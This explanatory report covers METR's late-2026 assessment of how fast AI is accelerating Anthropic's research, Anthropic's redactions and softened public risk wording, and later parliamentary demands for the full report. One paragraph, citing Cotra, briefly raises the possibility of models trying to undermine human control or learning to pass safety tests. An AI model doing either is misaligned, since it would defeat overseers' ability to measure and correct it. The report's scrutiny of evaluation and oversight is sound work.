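Charnock and colleagues expect evaluation teams to need a wider range of expertise as the work gets harder, and suggest involving several organisations where necessary. METR brought in Redwood Research for the investigation at OpenAI. A university group with a specialist skill, such as detecting deception from a model's activations, could join an assessment in the same way. Its members would have to pass the company's vetting and accept its redactions, which is awkward for a doctoral student who needs to publish. Cooling-off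 periods could also restrict where they worked next.

Most academics will benefit mainly from the published reports, which could show which internal tests companies use, where those tests fail and which problems deserve study on open models. How useful the reports are will depend on how much evidence is left after the company redacts them.

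## The first assessment from inside a company and what was removed from it, November 2026

On 5 November 2026 METR published its assessment of how much AI was speeding up research and development at Anthropic. METR concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. Anthropic could not stop METR from publishing this, but removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

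If AI speeds up AI development, new models may arrive sooner, and outsiders will have less time to test each one before the next is in use. Outsiders cannot tell from a company's released products how much AI is speeding up its work, so METR needed Anthropic's own records, including some that Anthropic least wanted its competitors to see.

### Eleven weeks of records and interviews

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, putting in the equivalent of about two and a half full-time workers, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and studied data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and how much the staff used AI. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of what else it saw, including measurements from different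 stages of training, Anthropic's own analyses of the speed-up and forecasts for a future model.

METR called this access unprecedented, and it was much deeper than in the earlier reviews. But Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, points out that Anthropic could decline individual requests, and that METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models. For those models, METR had less than black-box access and relied on benchmark scores Anthropic supplied.

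METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's capabilities were growing faster than before, and how much of any change was due to AI. The first question is easier, though the answer is still very uncertain.

### How METR arrived at "around twice"

The public part of the estimate uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI designed to combine a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. METR found that Anthropic's best score rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before.

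Unreleased models affected this result. METR could place them on the same timeline as the others by using the date each became available to most of Anthropic's employees. Mowshowitz reports that adding recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7, the figure in an earlier Anthropic system card, to about 1.9. The internal models also made a lasting change look more likely than a single jump.

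The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not METR's choice of models or its assumption about how the difficulty of benchmark tasks is distributed. Other reasonable choices give estimates from 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. Brinsa reports that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

Bot Mutiny also reports that the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers, which is another reason for caution. METR suggested that the figures for Anthropic's older models might have been too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. Anthropic may also have had an unusually slow period before October 2025, which would make normal progress afterwards look fast. Its models now score so highly on many benchmarks that these tests can no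 longer register much improvement.

METR combined the benchmark result with the confidential evidence to reach its overall estimate of "around twice the rate" of March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. Most, but not all, of the team agreed with the estimate. The estimate applies only to well-specified tasks, where someone can clearly define success and grade the result. Progress on open-ended work, such as deciding which experiment to run next, could be slower.

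### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. By that estimate, if Anthropic's pace has doubled, it would be about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's contribution.

The evidence for the 80% is weaker than the evidence for the doubling. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal Slack polls in October, staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. Brinsa reports that METR treated this as very loose evidence, which seems right, because a researcher who can set up an experiment 12 times faster may still have to wait just as long for the training run, and the result may be useless.

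METR was confident that Anthropic had not simply increased its computing power faster than before. Kaplan's later disclosure about the computing power behind the 2026 Claude models fits this conclusion, though it also comes from Anthropic. METR thought that factors other than AI had probably played a large part in the speed-up in late 2025. Anthropic's own staff disagreed about how much of it came from AI.

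METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help. Researchers at the company described "signs of life" suggesting it might do so soon.

### Two versions of the August risk report

On the same day, METR published a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). In May, METR had found that an earlier version of this section did not adequately support its conclusion. The new review concerns the report Anthropic published in August, and METR had read a private version of it as well as the public one.

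METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models of 15 July was low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold by then. These findings are compatible because an early warning has to come while the risk is still low. A company that has crossed such a threshold should presumably be preparing stronger safeguards, but a reader who hears only that METR agreed the risk was low will probably conclude that nothing needs to change.

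The public and private versions of Anthropic's report gave different impressions of how close AI had come to doubling the speed of the company's research. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

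According to Brinsa, METR used figures in the private version to calculate that the speed-up was 1.97 by one of Anthropic's leading indicators. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than the public version's "less than two". The public wording was literally accurate, but if the estimate could be wrong by only 5% in either direction, the true value could be anywhere from about 1.87 to 2.07. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that Anthropic acknowledged growing uncertainty about the risks in the public version. Readers of that version would still hardly have guessed that the company thought it might already have passed a factor of two.

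METR's estimate of "around twice" doesn't settle whether Anthropic was right in August. Anthropic compared its speed with what it would have been without AI, while METR compared it with the company's past speed, which already included some help from AI. METR's rough figures imply that the extra help since October 2025 made Anthropic about 1.7 times as fast (2 divided by 1.2). Including the help AI gave before then would raise this by an unknown amount. METR's figures are also for October, when Anthropic may have had better models than in July.

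After the assessment, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own view, thought Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy, as Mowshowitz quotes her. If experts can disagree with a company about whether it has crossed its own threshold, the numbers behind the company's judgement matter a great deal.

### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from both texts. Under the transparency approach it had set out on 14 October, METR could disclose any use of that right and whether a finding depended significantly on the removed information. METR made these disclosures at the top of both publications. In the companion review, it wrote that it had described every redaction important to its conclusions. In the main assessment, it wrote that Anthropic had removed "a majority of the evidence we found most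 informative".

This was new. METR (2025) had accepted the small redactions in Anthropic's first sabotage report, and in March 2026 METR found that the removed passages had little influence on its conclusions.

METR's assessment included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Bot Mutiny lists the withheld items, which appear here beside what METR could publish on the same subjects.

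| Subject | What METR could publish | What Anthropic withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Pace of improvement | Growth on the benchmark index, including unreleased models, with several ranges | Key intermediate measures |
| Causes | METR's estimate of AI's share, and its judgement that faster growth in computing power was not the cause | Estimates of algorithmic progress |
| Obstacles to further acceleration | METR's general conclusion, which Mowshowitz summarises as no bottleneck that would prevent it | Details of the bottlenecks |
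| Future models | The fact that METR had seen forecasts | Details of the forecasts |

For anyone who wants to check METR's explanation, the most serious omission is probably algorithmic progress, meaning improvement from better methods rather than more computing power. If AI is helping researchers find better methods, the effect should appear there. The missing details on bottlenecks and forecasts matter more for the future. An acceleration that a chip shortage will soon slow calls for a different response from one that will continue, and readers have only METR's conclusion to rely on.

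METR also warned that it could not describe some of the redactions clearly without revealing what Anthropic wanted kept secret, so the list of redactions is somewhat vague. But METR says the table and notes in the text cover every redaction that was important to its conclusions.

METR had also planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between improving capabilities and working on safety. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped this part midway through, before METR had reached any conclusion. In September Amodei had called on AI companies to slow down so that safety measures could catch up, and those figures would have helped outsiders judge whether his own company was doing so. A right to report redactions helps little here, because METR had no finding to redact. Readers know about the check only because METR disclosed that Anthropic had dropped it.

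### What readers can and cannot verify

An outside researcher can test Anthropic's released models on public benchmarks and see whether the trend looks similar. She can also question METR's assumptions, since METR published results under several alternatives. These checks are enough to show that Anthropic has probably accelerated, but not by how much. She cannot test the unreleased models, and METR did not test them either.

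She also cannot tell how much the confidential evidence should change her mind. METR implied that it strengthened the case for a large acceleration, but also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain. Readers have to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty, because a second expert could examine the same records in good faith and arrive at 1.4.

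Anthropic's agreement with METR is some reassurance, but the company's staff were looking at the same data, and the conclusion was not clearly against the company's interests. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) noted that the company was about to sell shares to the public and that some investors would welcome news that it was improving its products twice as fast. The same finding was awkward for a chief executive who had just asked the industry to slow down, so it is hard to say whether the company's incentives favored it.

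METR disclosed a possible conflict of interest. During this period, one team member had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. Perhaps for that reason, it reported Anthropic's explanation for the redactions without endorsing it, whereas in earlier reviews it had judged whether the redactions were justified. But it wrote that the public had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

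### Were the redactions justified?

Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is partly a safety argument, because if AI progress is already dangerously fast, helping competitors move faster would increase the danger. In October Anthropic had said that it could not publish everything relevant to safety, including commercially sensitive details of computing power and training, so it would show this information to outside evaluators and let them report their conclusions.

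Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy, defended the redactions in similar terms but admitted that they made METR's work harder to check. Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but accepted that there would have been no report without them. His position is reasonable, because no law obliged Anthropic to let METR in, and a company that expected to lose its trade secrets would not have done so.

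Revealing information that helps a competitor also costs Anthropic money, so nobody outside the company can tell which concern decided a particular redaction. The argument is also stronger for some items than for others. An explanation of how Anthropic got round a bottleneck could clearly help another developer. A competitor would probably learn little about improving its own algorithms from a single figure for how much faster Anthropic's were improving, though it might learn how far behind it was.

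*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), published six weeks before the assessment, made a broader case against relying on confidential evidence. Cotra argued that the study of how people might lose control of AI is so new that companies don't yet make structured safety claims that an auditor could simply confirm or reject. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a model would try to undermine human control, and a model may have learned in training to do well on the tests. In her view, the field can't develop safety standards if it depends on opaque judgement. A financial auditor can keep a client's records private partly because other accountants know what the auditor should have done with them. Evaluators of AI research have no such shared method, so secrecy does more damage there.

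### Remedies for heavy redaction

The easiest improvement would be to publish less precise figures. Anthropic could, for example, have let METR publish how fast algorithmic progress was compared with its past rate, without the underlying numbers. It could also agree to release the removed passages after a fixed period, when competitors would have less to learn from them. If AI progress has doubled in speed, these secrets should lose their value sooner. But the public would get the evidence too late to influence decisions about the models it concerned.

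A second reviewer could examine the full evidence and publish a separate estimate without revealing anything new to competitors. This would help most where the evidence is ambiguous, as it was here. The reviewer could also judge each redaction, and ideally would not need Anthropic's goodwill for its next project. The AI Evaluator Forum's conditions already call for companies to admit several evaluators and let them disagree, but it would be hard to find another team with the necessary skills and security.

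Someone with public authority could also read the full report in confidence. Signatories of the EU Code already send the AI Office more than they publish, and OpenAI has agreed that a board committee will receive Transluce's unredacted findings. A regulator would be a better recipient than a board committee, because it answers to the public and may be able to act on what it reads. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic. A subpoena would not require the company's consent.

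On 27 November Liam Byrne, the MP who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science, gave Anthropic a week to hand over the full report or explain each redaction (Faisal, 2026, *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report*). White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, refused on the day of the deadline. She gave one general reason for all the redactions, that the information was commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers. She accepted that this made METR's work hard to verify and called it "a trade-off, and one that we continue to assess".

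Byrne (2026) replied the same day. He accepted that there was a case for not publishing commercial secrets, but not for withholding them from a committee that would read them in confidence, and he asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. He also thought Anthropic's reasoning added to concerns that AI companies put competition before public safety. White's letter does not answer his argument for confidential access, since a confidential copy would help competitors only if it leaked.
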